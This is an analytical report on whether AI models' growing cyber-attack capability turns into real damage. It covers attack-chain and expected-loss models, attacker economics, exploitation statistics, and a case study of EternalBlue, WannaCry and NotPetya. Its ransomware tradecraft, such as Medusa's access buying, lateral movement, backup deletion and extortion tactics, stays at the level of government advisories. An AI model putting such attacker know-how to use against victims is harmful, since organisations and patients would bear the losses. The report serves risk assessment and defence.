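# AI cyber capability and cyber damage: how attackers' aims, adoption and defenders' responses decide the outcome

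## From capability to damage: the terms and the steps between

AI models can do a good deal of the technical work of breaking into computers. They can read a program's code, find flaws in it, and write code that exploits them to gain access. In a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held for AI systems, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Defenders also need to find flaws, so researchers call this capability dual-use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence.

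Damage does not necessarily rise as AI models get better at breaking into computers. A model's skill causes harm only if someone decides to use it against a particular victim, gets through several other steps, and reaches something valuable before the defenders block access. Realised harm is the victim's resulting loss of money, data or working time, along with any repairs and physical damage. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers were using AI in their operations. They could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, partly because a rise in recorded attacks can also come from better detection.

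### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do, such as log in without a password. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can write a patch, a correction that each customer then has to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A known vulnerability is one that is public, usually with a patch available.

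Known vulnerabilities remain useful to attackers because of the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what flaw it fixes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency showing that in most cases an exploit is circulating in criminal forums within a week of the patch, while a tenth of devices may still lack the patch four months later.

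An agent is an AI model set up to run tools and take many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. It can scan a network, try an exploit, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot can explain a vulnerability to a person, who then has to act on it.

### An ordinary ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the victim cannot read them without paying for the key. One variant, Medusa, has hit more than 500 victims since 2021. Its developers supply it to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out many of the attacks. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), a US government advisory last updated in August 2026, describes the method.

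The attackers start by choosing a target, mostly organisations with unpatched software. They follow announcements of new vulnerabilities and look for organisations that run the affected product. Their victims are often hospitals and other health organisations, though the group does not concentrate on any one sector.

Then they need a way into the network. They can buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the entry; Medusa's operators offer brokers between $100 and $1 million. They can also use an exploit or phishing, which means tricking an employee into giving up a password. Medusa uses newly announced exploits within 24 hours, and investigators have seen it use some up to a week before the vulnerability became public. Yet CISA, FBI and HHS see no sign that it develops exploits itself. An AI model that discovers new flaws would give these attackers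 something they already get from other people, perhaps sooner or more cheaply.

Access to one machine rarely justifies a large ransom, so the attackers map the network, steal administrators' passwords and spread to other machines. For this they need to know how company networks are run and to go unnoticed. They often use remote-access programs that the victim's staff already use, so the intrusion looks like routine maintenance. They copy valuable files to their own servers before starting the encryption program, which first shuts down backup and security services and deletes the system's recovery copies.

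The attackers have to do more work to get paid. The ransom note gives the victim 48 hours to make contact, and if the victim does not, the attackers phone or write. They base the demand on the victim's published revenue and threaten to release the stolen files when a countdown ends. The victim can pay $10,000 to extend the countdown by a day. The developers may handle negotiations for newer affiliates. Paying does not always end the extortion. After one victim paid, a second Medusa criminal claimed that the negotiator had stolen the money and asked for half of it again.

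Security specialists call a sequence like this an attack chain. Since the attacker must get through every necessary step, Murray and colleagues multiply the chances:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing one step, given that the attacker has passed the steps before it. In an invented chain of five steps, four with a 90% chance and one with a 10% chance, the whole attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. An AI model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 10%, whereas one that lifted the hard step from 10% to 50% would raise it to about 33%. The hard step is the bottleneck because it limits the attack's chance of success however easy the other steps become. The calculation treats each step as either passed or failed, but real attacks can partly succeed. For example, a Medusa affiliate whose encryption fails may still have stolen files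 to sell.

### One flaw in two sets of hands

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a serious flaw in a database engine that many products use. The flaw was a memory corruption bug, a mistake in how a program handles its memory that can let an attacker take control of the machine.

An attacker who found such a flaw first would keep it secret, write an exploit that works reliably outside the laboratory, look for an organisation whose copy of the engine they can reach, and continue the attack chain. The maker of the engine would confirm the flaw, fix the code, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and release a patch. Companies that use the engine in their own products would then have to update those products, and their customers would have to install the updates. The model would have done the same work for both the attacker and the maker, but the remaining work differs. The attacker has to go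 through victims one by one or automate the job, while the maker can release a single patch for everyone, though it protects only those who install it.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert assessment, argues that attackers will gain first. An attacker needs only one usable vulnerability, while a defender has to cover every system. AI also shortens the attacker's work more readily, because one person or agent can search for flaws and write deceptive messages alone. Checking alerts and installing patches require several teams to coordinate, and a hasty change can stop a business from working. Over a longer period, the National Academies expect that defenders could gain the advantage, since they can see inside their own systems and could have AI check them continuously. This is a forecast, and the National Academies acknowledge that there is no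 widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs attack or defense.

### The loss identity

A simple piece of accounting keeps these influences apart:

**expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success**

The loss is an average over some period, such as a year. The number of attempts depends on how many attackers there are, what they want, what an attack costs them, and how far they have adopted AI. Adoption means regularly using AI in real operations, rather than trying it or talking about it. Attackers also leave many working exploits unused because the return is too low.

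Murray and colleagues use the same identity but split the first term into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes. They apply it to ransomware attacks on small firms through a flaw in an internet-facing program. Without AI, they estimate, about 10 criminal groups make 200 attempts a year each. Roughly 10% of the attempts succeed technically, and about 30% of those bring in a ransom, which gives 2,000 attempts, 200 break-ins and 60 payments a year. The inputs are uncertain, and the plausible number of groups ranges from 1 to 40. In choosing them, the researchers reckoned that a ten-person group could realistically manage about 150 attacks a year, because moving through a network takes hours of skilled manual work. An AI agent that did this work would raise this limit, although a group would still need servers and would still have to worry about the police.

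An invented example shows how the terms combine. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a set of similar firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. AI then doubles the number of attempts and would raise the success rate to 8%, but faster patching halves it to 4%.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
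|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $1.0 million |
| Attackers use AI, patching unchanged | 2,000 | 8% | $20,000 | $3.2 million |
| Attackers use AI, patching faster | 2,000 | 4% | $20,000 | $1.6 million |
| No AI for attackers, patching faster | 1,000 | 2.5% | $20,000 | $0.5 million |

Losses rise by 60%, whereas the attackers' gains alone would have more than tripled them. If the defenders had cut the chance of success to below 2.5%, losses would have fallen, even though attackers made twice as many attempts with better tools.

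Attackers control the number of attempts most directly, and they also influence the other two terms by choosing their victims. AI developers can make misuse harder by blocking accounts and refusing requests, which should reduce attempts or make them less effective. But a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that strict refusals can hamper defenders. Police can arrest criminals or seize their servers, but the results are hard to predict. After police disrupted LockBit, once a leading ransomware operation, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68, according to a count that Murray and colleagues cite.

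Software makers and their customers work mainly to make attacks less likely to succeed, but organisations can also limit the damage from a successful attack. In August 2026 American and South Korean agencies published advice on Gunra, a ransomware operation that gets in mainly through known vulnerabilities in firewalls and remote-access equipment. FBI, CISA, DC3, NSA, USSS and KNPA's *#StopRansomware* (2026) recommends patching the flaws that attackers already use, dividing networks into separate segments, and keeping tested backups offline. Patching makes entry less likely. Segments confine an intruder to part of the network, and backups let a victim restore its files without paying for the key. But Gunra's users copy files before encrypting them, and backups don't help with stolen data, so the third term, the damage from each successful attack, falls only partly.

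The terms also affect one another. A higher chance of success may attract more attackers. Cheap automation could make small firms worth attacking for the first time, which would raise the number of attempts and lower the average loss per success. A test of a model's skill measures only part of this. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) treats a capability test as a way to identify a hazard and learn something about its frequency, and leaves the consequences to be established separately. Success on a simulated network, for instance, is evidence about the second term under the conditions of the test.

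### Uplift

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with an AI model beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. What would have happened without the model can differ greatly from what happened before. In the invented example, losses rose from $1 million to $1.6 million. But if the firms would have patched faster anyway, the loss without AI in the attackers' hands would have been $500,000, as in the table's last row. The attackers' use of AI then accounts for $1.1 million, more than the $600,000 rise. Uplift can also be overstated. If a criminal uses a model to write an exploit that a broker would have sold for $500, counting the victim's whole loss as uplift would overstate it, since the attack would probably have gone ahead without the model.

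Researchers can measure some of this by experiment. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. The study can show whether people perform better with the model, but not how many criminals will adopt it.

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts. With patching unchanged, the invented example has an efficacy uplift of 1.6 and a volume uplift of 2, which multiply to give the 3.2-fold rise in losses. The third kind, target uplift, is the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, and Murray and colleagues offer no simple formula for it.

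When they applied the method to nine kinds of attack, they estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven. No single term accounted for most of the increase across the nine. These figures deserve little weight as forecasts, and the researchers call them illustrative. Most came from a language model prompted to answer as five different security experts. Nine human experts also judged one of the scenarios, ransomware against small firms, and expected a much larger increase in losses than the model did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons.

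## Why attackers leave most usable exploits alone

People attack computers to get something they want, and they take the easiest route open to them, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. Most can already succeed by phishing, by trying stolen passwords on other sites, or by exploiting known vulnerabilities. Saxe therefore disagrees with the many commentators who predicted a matching rise in attacks when Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, arrived in 2026. In Saxe's view, a shortage of new exploits does not limit most attackers, so a model that supplies more would leave most of their work unchanged.

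Saxe supports this with earlier predictions about AI-driven scams and misinformation. Chatbots that write fluent messages, voice systems that can hold a phone conversation and tools for faking video are all cheap and need little skill. If capability alone drove attacks, these tools should have greatly increased scams and misinformation, but Saxe sees far less of both than people forecast. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and equipment than using an AI-written phishing message, so adoption should be slower still. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Saxe gives no figures, and one reader replied with US crime reports showing that fraud losses had risen steadily since 2020.

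Saxe does expect attackers to take up AI gradually, and proposes three questions for judging the risk:

- What goals could attackers pursue with the newest models that were out of their reach before?
- Which groups does a lack of vulnerability research hold back now, and how much more would they do without that limit?
- What cultural and organisational barriers will slow adoption, and by how much?

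The answers will differ between groups. The Medusa ransomware operation, which already gets its exploits from others, would probably gain less from a flaw-finding model than a team with skilled operators and no exploits of its own. Criminthe forums offer some evidence on the third question.

### An attack has to pay on average

An older economic argument underlies Saxe's. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) tried to explain why so many careless people escape harm. Most of the roughly two billion internet users at the time ignored most of the security advice they received, yet estimates put the share whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%.

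Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the basic condition for an attacker who wants money:

**E{G} − C > 0**

E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including the failures. C is the cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. If attacks cost nothing, every target would be worth attacking all the time. Herley considers cost the main limit on attackers and offers spam as evidence, arguing that it would crowd out all other traffic if it were free to send.

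Florêncio and Herley work this out for an attacker who tries the same method on a large number of people. The attack pays only if

**(1 − Pr{SP}) × Σᵢ Pr{eᵢ(k)} Gᵢ > Cⱼ(N, k)**

Here k is the method and N is the number of people attacked. Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from person i if the method works, and Pr{eᵢ(k)} is the chance that it works, given the effort eᵢ that person i has put into guarding against it. Pr{SP} is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud even if the method works on the person. The right side is the cost to attacker j of reaching all N people. The attacker has to add up the gains over everyone because they can't tell in advance who will be an easy victim.

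Their best-known example is a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The script then gets into one account for every million people it tries. If a hundred attackers run the same script, they all reach the same account and have to share the money in it. If the account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of $1 per million people, so the attack is profitable only if searching that many people costs less than $1. The careless customer is fairly safe as long as most other people are careful, because their caution makes the attack unprofitable.

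Even a profitable attack can go unused because another is more profitable. Researchers found an elegant way to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection.

Breaking into an account may also be easier than getting money out of it. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, who receive stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule lasts for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules, rather than of stealing passwords, limits this trade. Ransomware has since loosened that limit for attacks on organisations, because the victim pays the attacker directly. Herley's low estimates of criminal income from consumer accounts are a poor guide to income from ransomware.

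### Why old exploits stay in use

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from an attacker who already has an exploit that works. Building another takes a large payment up front, whereas keeping the old one going costs little. Patching gradually removes its targets, and at some point a replacement becomes worth the money. Until then, the attacker waits. The condition for waiting is

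**C(v|V) / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × (θ_new − θ_old)**

V is the set of vulnerabilities the attacker already exploits, v is a new one, and C(v|V) is the cost of adding an exploit for v. N is the number of target systems, and r is the revenue from each compromised system. θ_old is the share of systems the existing exploits can reach, and θ_new is the share they can reach together with the new exploit. Defenders patch at rate λ. δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how strongly they prefer money now to money later.

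In an invented example, 100,000 systems are worth $10 each, so rN is $1 million, and the new exploit reaches a further 5% of them. If λ is nine times δ, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, and the attacker waits if the exploit costs more than $5,000. An AI model that cut the cost from $20,000 to $2,000 would change the decision. But if the new vulnerability is in a software version the attacker can already break into, the additional share is zero, and the attacker waits if the exploit costs anything at all. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will mostly keep to one reliable exploit per software version.

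They tested the model on records from Symantec, a security company whose products had logged attacks on more than a million computers, each for up to three years. They extracted the data in July 2013, paired successive attacks on similar machines, and checked whether the second attack in each pair used the same vulnerability as the first. This gave them about 2.3 million observations.

In all four kinds of software examined, a second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first. A new vulnerability became as likely as the old one only when the two attacks were about 800 days apart. At a gap of 1,000 days, about 20% of cases still involved the same exploit. The prediction about software versions held less consistently. For server software, attacks on a second flaw in the same version were about as common as attacks on a flaw in a different version.

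Internet Explorer 7 seemed to be a clear exception to the rule, because attackers used two different flaws in the same version. Allodi and colleagues looked at the published exploit code and found that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed, so it had taken almost no effort to make. They reasonably count this as support for the model. It is also a small historical example of attackers using a new exploit when it takes little effort to make, even though they already have one that works.

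The evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Allodi and colleagues could not observe what exploits cost or earned, so they used standard ratings of each flaw's complexity and impact as substitutes. The simpler version of their statistical analysis explains roughly 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. They also acknowledge that attackers may reuse exploits because few people have the skill to write them and those people have limited time, but they doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. The reason for reuse still matters for predicting AI's effect. An AI that writes new exploits removes any scarcity of skilled writers, but if attackers reuse old exploits because those still make money, it changes little until its price is very low.

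### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

More recent data also show attackers concentrating on a small share of the available vulnerabilities. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, about 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever shown signs of exploitation, and fewer than 5% of those have been used against more than a tenth of organisations. Old flaws remain popular, as the work-averse model predicts, and 38% of exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities published more than ten years ago.

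The share is lower for recent vulnerabilities, which attackers have had less time to use. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation through more than 500 data sources, found that attackers had exploited barely 1% of the more than 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025. It added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities that year, but fewer than half were published in 2025. The rest were older vulnerabilities that attackers had started to exploit, or whose exploitation investigators had only just detected.

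VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number newly published in that period. A year earlier the ratio was 1.9%. It fell even though the number exploited was about 12% above the half-yearly average for 2025, because publication grew much faster, to roughly 35,000 new vulnerabilities in six months. Part of the rise in exploited vulnerabilities may come from better detection. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the company started to add evidence from vulnerable machines that it sets up to attract attackers.

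VulnCheck's data included 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the overall rate, so attackers do not seem more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. The count leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret, which would worry defenders most.

None of these percentages measures the share of *usable* exploits that attackers leave alone. They make attackers look choosier than they are, because many published vulnerabilities can't be exploited reliably or affect products hardly anyone runs, and because some exploitation goes undetected.

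Attackers also seem to be moving faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, although the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. VulnCheck also found that more than half of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 first became known because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days, so some ransomware groups may depend on new exploits more than Saxe's account suggests. But that ransomware figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not attacks, so a zero-day used in two attacks counts as much as an old flaw used in hundreds.

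### What else limits the number of attacks

Suppose an attack takes a criminal group 100 hours of work, 30 of them spent finding and preparing an exploit. If AI eliminates those 30 hours, each attack takes 70 hours, and the group can carry out at most 100/70, or about 1.43, times as many attacks. In general, removing a step that takes up a fraction f of the work multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program speeds up when one part of it runs faster.

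| What AI changes | Hours per attack | Attacks in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Exploits take no time | 70 | 1.43 |
| Exploits take no time, all other work takes half as long | 35 | 2.86 |
| AI does everything except 5 hours of human work | 5 | 20 |

The first improvement raises the group's output by less than half, while later ones multiply it. A group can therefore get modest results from AI for some time, then much larger ones once the last slow steps become faster. The calculation assumes that labour is what limits the group's output and that the group spends the hours it saves on more attacks.

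An attacker that could use more exploits may choose not to. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, an analysis that draws on a panel of security experts, gives several reasons why more capability might not bring many more successful attacks, including diminishing returns. An attacker who sends tailored phishing emails to a company starts with the employees who are easiest to identify and write to convincingly, so additional emails go to worse prospects. One of the experts describes the same pattern in ransomware. When a cheap exploit appears, the groups scan the internet for exposed organisations and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. Attacks then subside until the next such exploit. This example partly counts against Saxe, because if groups are waiting for the next cheap exploit, a model that finds exploits faster would shorten the wait.

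Every attempt also risks detection. When one employee reports a phishing email, the administrator can block similar messages to everyone else, and a security provider can do the same for all its customers. Once defenders notice a zero-day, it soon becomes a known vulnerability with a patch. Zero-days are expensive to find, so their owners use them sparingly. An attacker with a steady supply of new ones from an AI model could use them more freely. Spies have more to lose, since a failed operation can expose their sources and methods along with the exploit.

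Fear of retaliation also deters some attackers. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Governments may hesitate because their own systems are vulnerable to a counterattack, or because they fear sanctions. AI does little to reduce these risks, and attackers who expand their operations may increase them.

Defenders also react when attacks increase. Victims train their staff and tighten their rules, and software makers give security a higher priority. Defenders can use the new tools too, most usefully before software is released, when they can remove a flaw that no attacker has had a chance to use. The Golden Gate Institute compares the overall effect to a thermostat, but a thermostat responds after the temperature has changed. Like the National Academies, the institute expects defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers, and the fastest attackers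 could target the slowest defenders in the meantime. The institute relies on expert judgement and examples, and does not estimate how strong any of these effects is.

### When more capability would bring more attacks

Saxe's argument is strongest for a tool that only finds flaws. An AI agent that also chose the targets, moved through their networks, sorted the stolen files and wrote to the victims would shorten most of the work that makes up the 100 hours in the example. The Golden Gate Institute expects a large effect when several capabilities together cover all the steps that limit a particular kind of attack. Attackers with such an agent would still need things that software cannot easily supply, such as trustworthy accomplices and a safe way to receive money.

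The argument also weakens if AI makes new kinds of victim profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks that scale from those that do not. Sending the same email to twice as many people takes hardly any more work, whereas researching twice as many people individually takes twice the work. Attackers who work on one victim at a time therefore need victims who are worth more than average. An AI agent could do much of that research and adapt the attack to each victim, so that targeting people individually would take little more effort than mass mailing.

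This would undermine the protection that Florêncio and Herley describe. Careless people escape because looking for each person's particular weakness costs attackers too much. Attacking people individually costs far more per person than attacking everyone at once. If the two costs became similar, a mistake would no longer be safe just because it was rare. An attacker could then check each customer for many such mistakes, such as using their dog's name as a password.

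Choosing victims could also become easier. If only one target in 10,000 would yield a profit and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, then by Herley's calculation the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Signs that strong are hard to find, and most profitable victims go unnoticed. A model that could examine a company's accounts, job advertisements and exposed systems might choose better than a criminal who selects targets by postcode, but this is conjecture and none of these works tests it.

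Attacks could increase abruptly as their cost falls, because they become profitable only once the average return exceeds the cost. Suppose an attempt on any firm in a group of small firms has a 1% chance of bringing in $20,000, an average of $200. Attackers seeking profit would leave these firms alone at $500 per attempt, and also at $250. If the cost fell to $150, each attempt would make an average profit of $50, and attackers would have reason to try every firm in the group. Nobody could have foreseen this increase from attack figures collected while the cost fell from $500 to $250. Competition and better defences would later reduce the profit, but some firms would suffer losses first.

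Finally, AI may reach attackers who do not fear retaliation or do not want money. One of the Golden Gate Institute's experts points out that many small nations cannot match today's cybercrime gangs, which AI could change. A government already at war has less reason to worry about a counterattack. A group that wants to cause disruption can stop once it has shut down the victim's systems, so it does not need money mules, a negotiator or a victim who can pay. Florêncio and Herley leave such attackers out of their model, and the low share of vulnerabilities that profit-seeking criminals exploit is weak evidence of how these attackers would behave.

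## EternalBlue: one exploit, three users, three outcomes

EternalBlue is an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used in secret for more than five years. It leaked in April 2017, and by the end of June two other groups had built it into their own programs, one to collect ransoms and the other to paralyse Ukraine. This was years before an AI model could have supplied such an exploit. All three users had the same way into a Windows computer but did very different harm, so the case is a useful, though imperfect, test of how far damage depends on what attackers want.

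### How it spread without a click

Windows computers share files over a network using a protocol called Server Message Block (SMB). A computer with sharing switched on automatically answers SMB messages from other machines. *MS17-010* (2017), Microsoft's notice for the patch, describes a serious flaw in an early version of SMB that let specially crafted messages make the receiving computer run the sender's code. An attacker only needed to reach an unpatched machine, and its owner did not have to open an attachment or give away a password.

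EternalBlue alone let an attacker into one computer at a time. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya added code that looked for more computers and copied the whole program to each one it could enter. A program that spreads by itself is called a worm. Its makers do no extra work for each additional machine, unlike an ordinary ransomware group.

Patching therefore has an unusually large effect on worms. Suppose each infected machine tries ten others an hour and one in ten is unpatched. The number of infected machines then doubles every hour, growing from one to more than 130,000 after 17 hours. If only one in twenty is unpatched, the number grows by half each hour and is still below 1,000 after 17 hours.

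### The NSA's five years

Former NSA employees described the agency's use of EternalBlue in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report. One called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In the early years it often crashed the target's computer, which could have exposed the operation, so operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The NSA later made the exploit more stable but still worried about losing control of it, since anyone who used it against the United States could have broken into Defense Department computers. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using it.

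No public figure exists for how many computers the NSA entered or what the targets lost. The NSA's use of the exploit did some harm, because stolen information is a loss to its owner, and every Windows user remained exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. But it did not shut down hospitals or factories, even though the NSA had the exploit in its most powerful form, as a zero-day. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by the time the two later groups used it.

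### From the patch to the attacks

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen hacking tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw, but Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that this patch credited nobody. It added that the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, so the NSA had reason to expect a leak. The group released EternalBlue on 14 April, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US agency CISA.

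| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

### WannaCry: an attack for ransom

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment in bitcoin. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* put the number above 300,000. The US government later blamed North Korea, so a state rather than an ordinary gang may have been seeking the ransom money.

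The attackers' bitcoin wallets had received only about $140,000 by August 2017, when somebody emptied them. That total is fairly firm because bitcoin payments are public, although its dollar value depends on the exchange rate. The worldwide damage is much less certain. Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risk for insurers, estimated it at up to $4 billion only days after the attack, before victims could have added up their costs. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, victims would have lost nearly $300 for every dollar the attackers collected.

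The best records come from England's National Health Service (NHS), which WannaCry's makers had not specifically targeted. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, as far as the authorities knew. The National Audit Office found that the health department did not know the cost of the disruption, which the department later estimated at about £92 million.

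### NotPetya: an attack to disrupt

NotPetya also demanded a ransom of $300 in bitcoin, but its makers do not seem to have cared about the money. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of the attack's economic effects, reports that they did not design the malware to keep track of the codes victims would need to recover their files. KCUR (2017) reported that victims had paid about $10,000 by the next morning. By then an email provider had blocked the address victims were supposed to write to, so the attackers' aims only partly explain the low takings.

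The British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) states that these are accusations, not convictions, and describes the wider campaign as an effort to undermine Ukraine and other targets for Russia's strategic benefit.

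Estimates of NotPetya's reach differ about tenfold. Microsoft's monitoring data showed fewer than 20,000 infected machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) gives about 200,000. Microsoft's figure is probably too low, because the shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk may have reinstalled some healthy machines as a precaution, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between its count and Microsoft's.

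The financial losses are better documented. Eight large companies outside Ukraine reported about $1.8 billion in costs, according to Crosignani and colleagues, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. The researchers then used records of which companies supply which others to estimate statistically how much profit these firms' customers lost. Their estimate was $7.3 billion, mostly among customers with few alternative suppliers.

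CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives a figure of up to $10 billion worldwide, which looks close to the total of those two amounts. That is weak confirmation, because Crosignani and colleagues left out companies in Ukraine, as well as hospitals and government bodies. The security company ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but this is probably a share of infections. If it were a share of financial losses, the eight firms' losses would imply more than $7 billion in Ukraine, or over 6% of the country's annual output.

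| User | Aim | Computers affected | Money collected | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence | No public figure | None sought | No public figure |
| WannaCry's makers | Ransom | 200,000 to over 300,000 | About $140,000 | Up to $4 billion |
| NotPetya's makers | Disruption | Under 20,000 to about 200,000 | About $10,000 by the next morning | $1.8 billion at eight firms; up to $10 billion in all |

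NotPetya probably affected fewer computers than WannaCry but cost more. In the loss identity, this means its loss per success was higher, as expected of a program built to put whole organisations out of action. Florêncio and Herley's condition for a profitable attack does not apply to NotPetya, because its makers were not seeking a profit.

### What else differed

Besides the attackers' aims, another difference was that WannaCry's makers had included a check, perhaps by mistake, that a defender could use to stop it. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that nobody owned the address and registered it on the evening of the first day. eSecurity Planet's *WannaCry Ransomware Lives On Despite Kill Switch, Microsoft Patches* describes the discovery as accidental.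 Over the next four months the NHS found 92 more organisations whose computers were contacting the address, though some were probably doing so as part of their own security work. WannaCry would have cost more without this kill switch, possibly more than NotPetya, so luck partly explains the difference in total damage.

NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue. Its makers broke into M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company that made accounting software firms used to file taxes, and sent out the program through the software's update service. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) explains that the program then collected passwords from the infected computer's memory, logged in to other machines on the network and started itself there with ordinary administration tools. The program also used EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance, on machines that lacked the patch. An administrator's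 password taken from one unpatched computer could therefore give it access to many patched ones. Some of NotPetya's victims would have suffered even without EternalBlue, but nobody has worked out how many.

These other methods also help explain where NotPetya spread. WannaCry scanned the whole internet, whereas NotPetya scanned mainly nearby addresses on the same network, researchers at the security company Symantec told eWeek. NotPetya also restarted each computer within about an hour, which limited its time to spread. Microsoft thought NotPetya's makers had limited its reach on purpose, according to Channel Post MEA. But an attacker's choice of target only loosely limits who gets hurt. NotPetya got into multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, and losses outside Ukraine reached billions of dollars.

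The state of the victims' networks also mattered. All the NHS organisations that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent urgent alerts in March and April but could not force anyone to act on them. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains* (2017) reported that Microsoft's March patch did not cover older versions of Windows, and that the company issued a patch for those only after WannaCry struck. When NotPetya followed 46 days later, owners had already had a very public warning, and Symantec's researchers thought that installed patches had slowed it. The React2Shell case, later in this report, covers the race between attackers and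 patching today.

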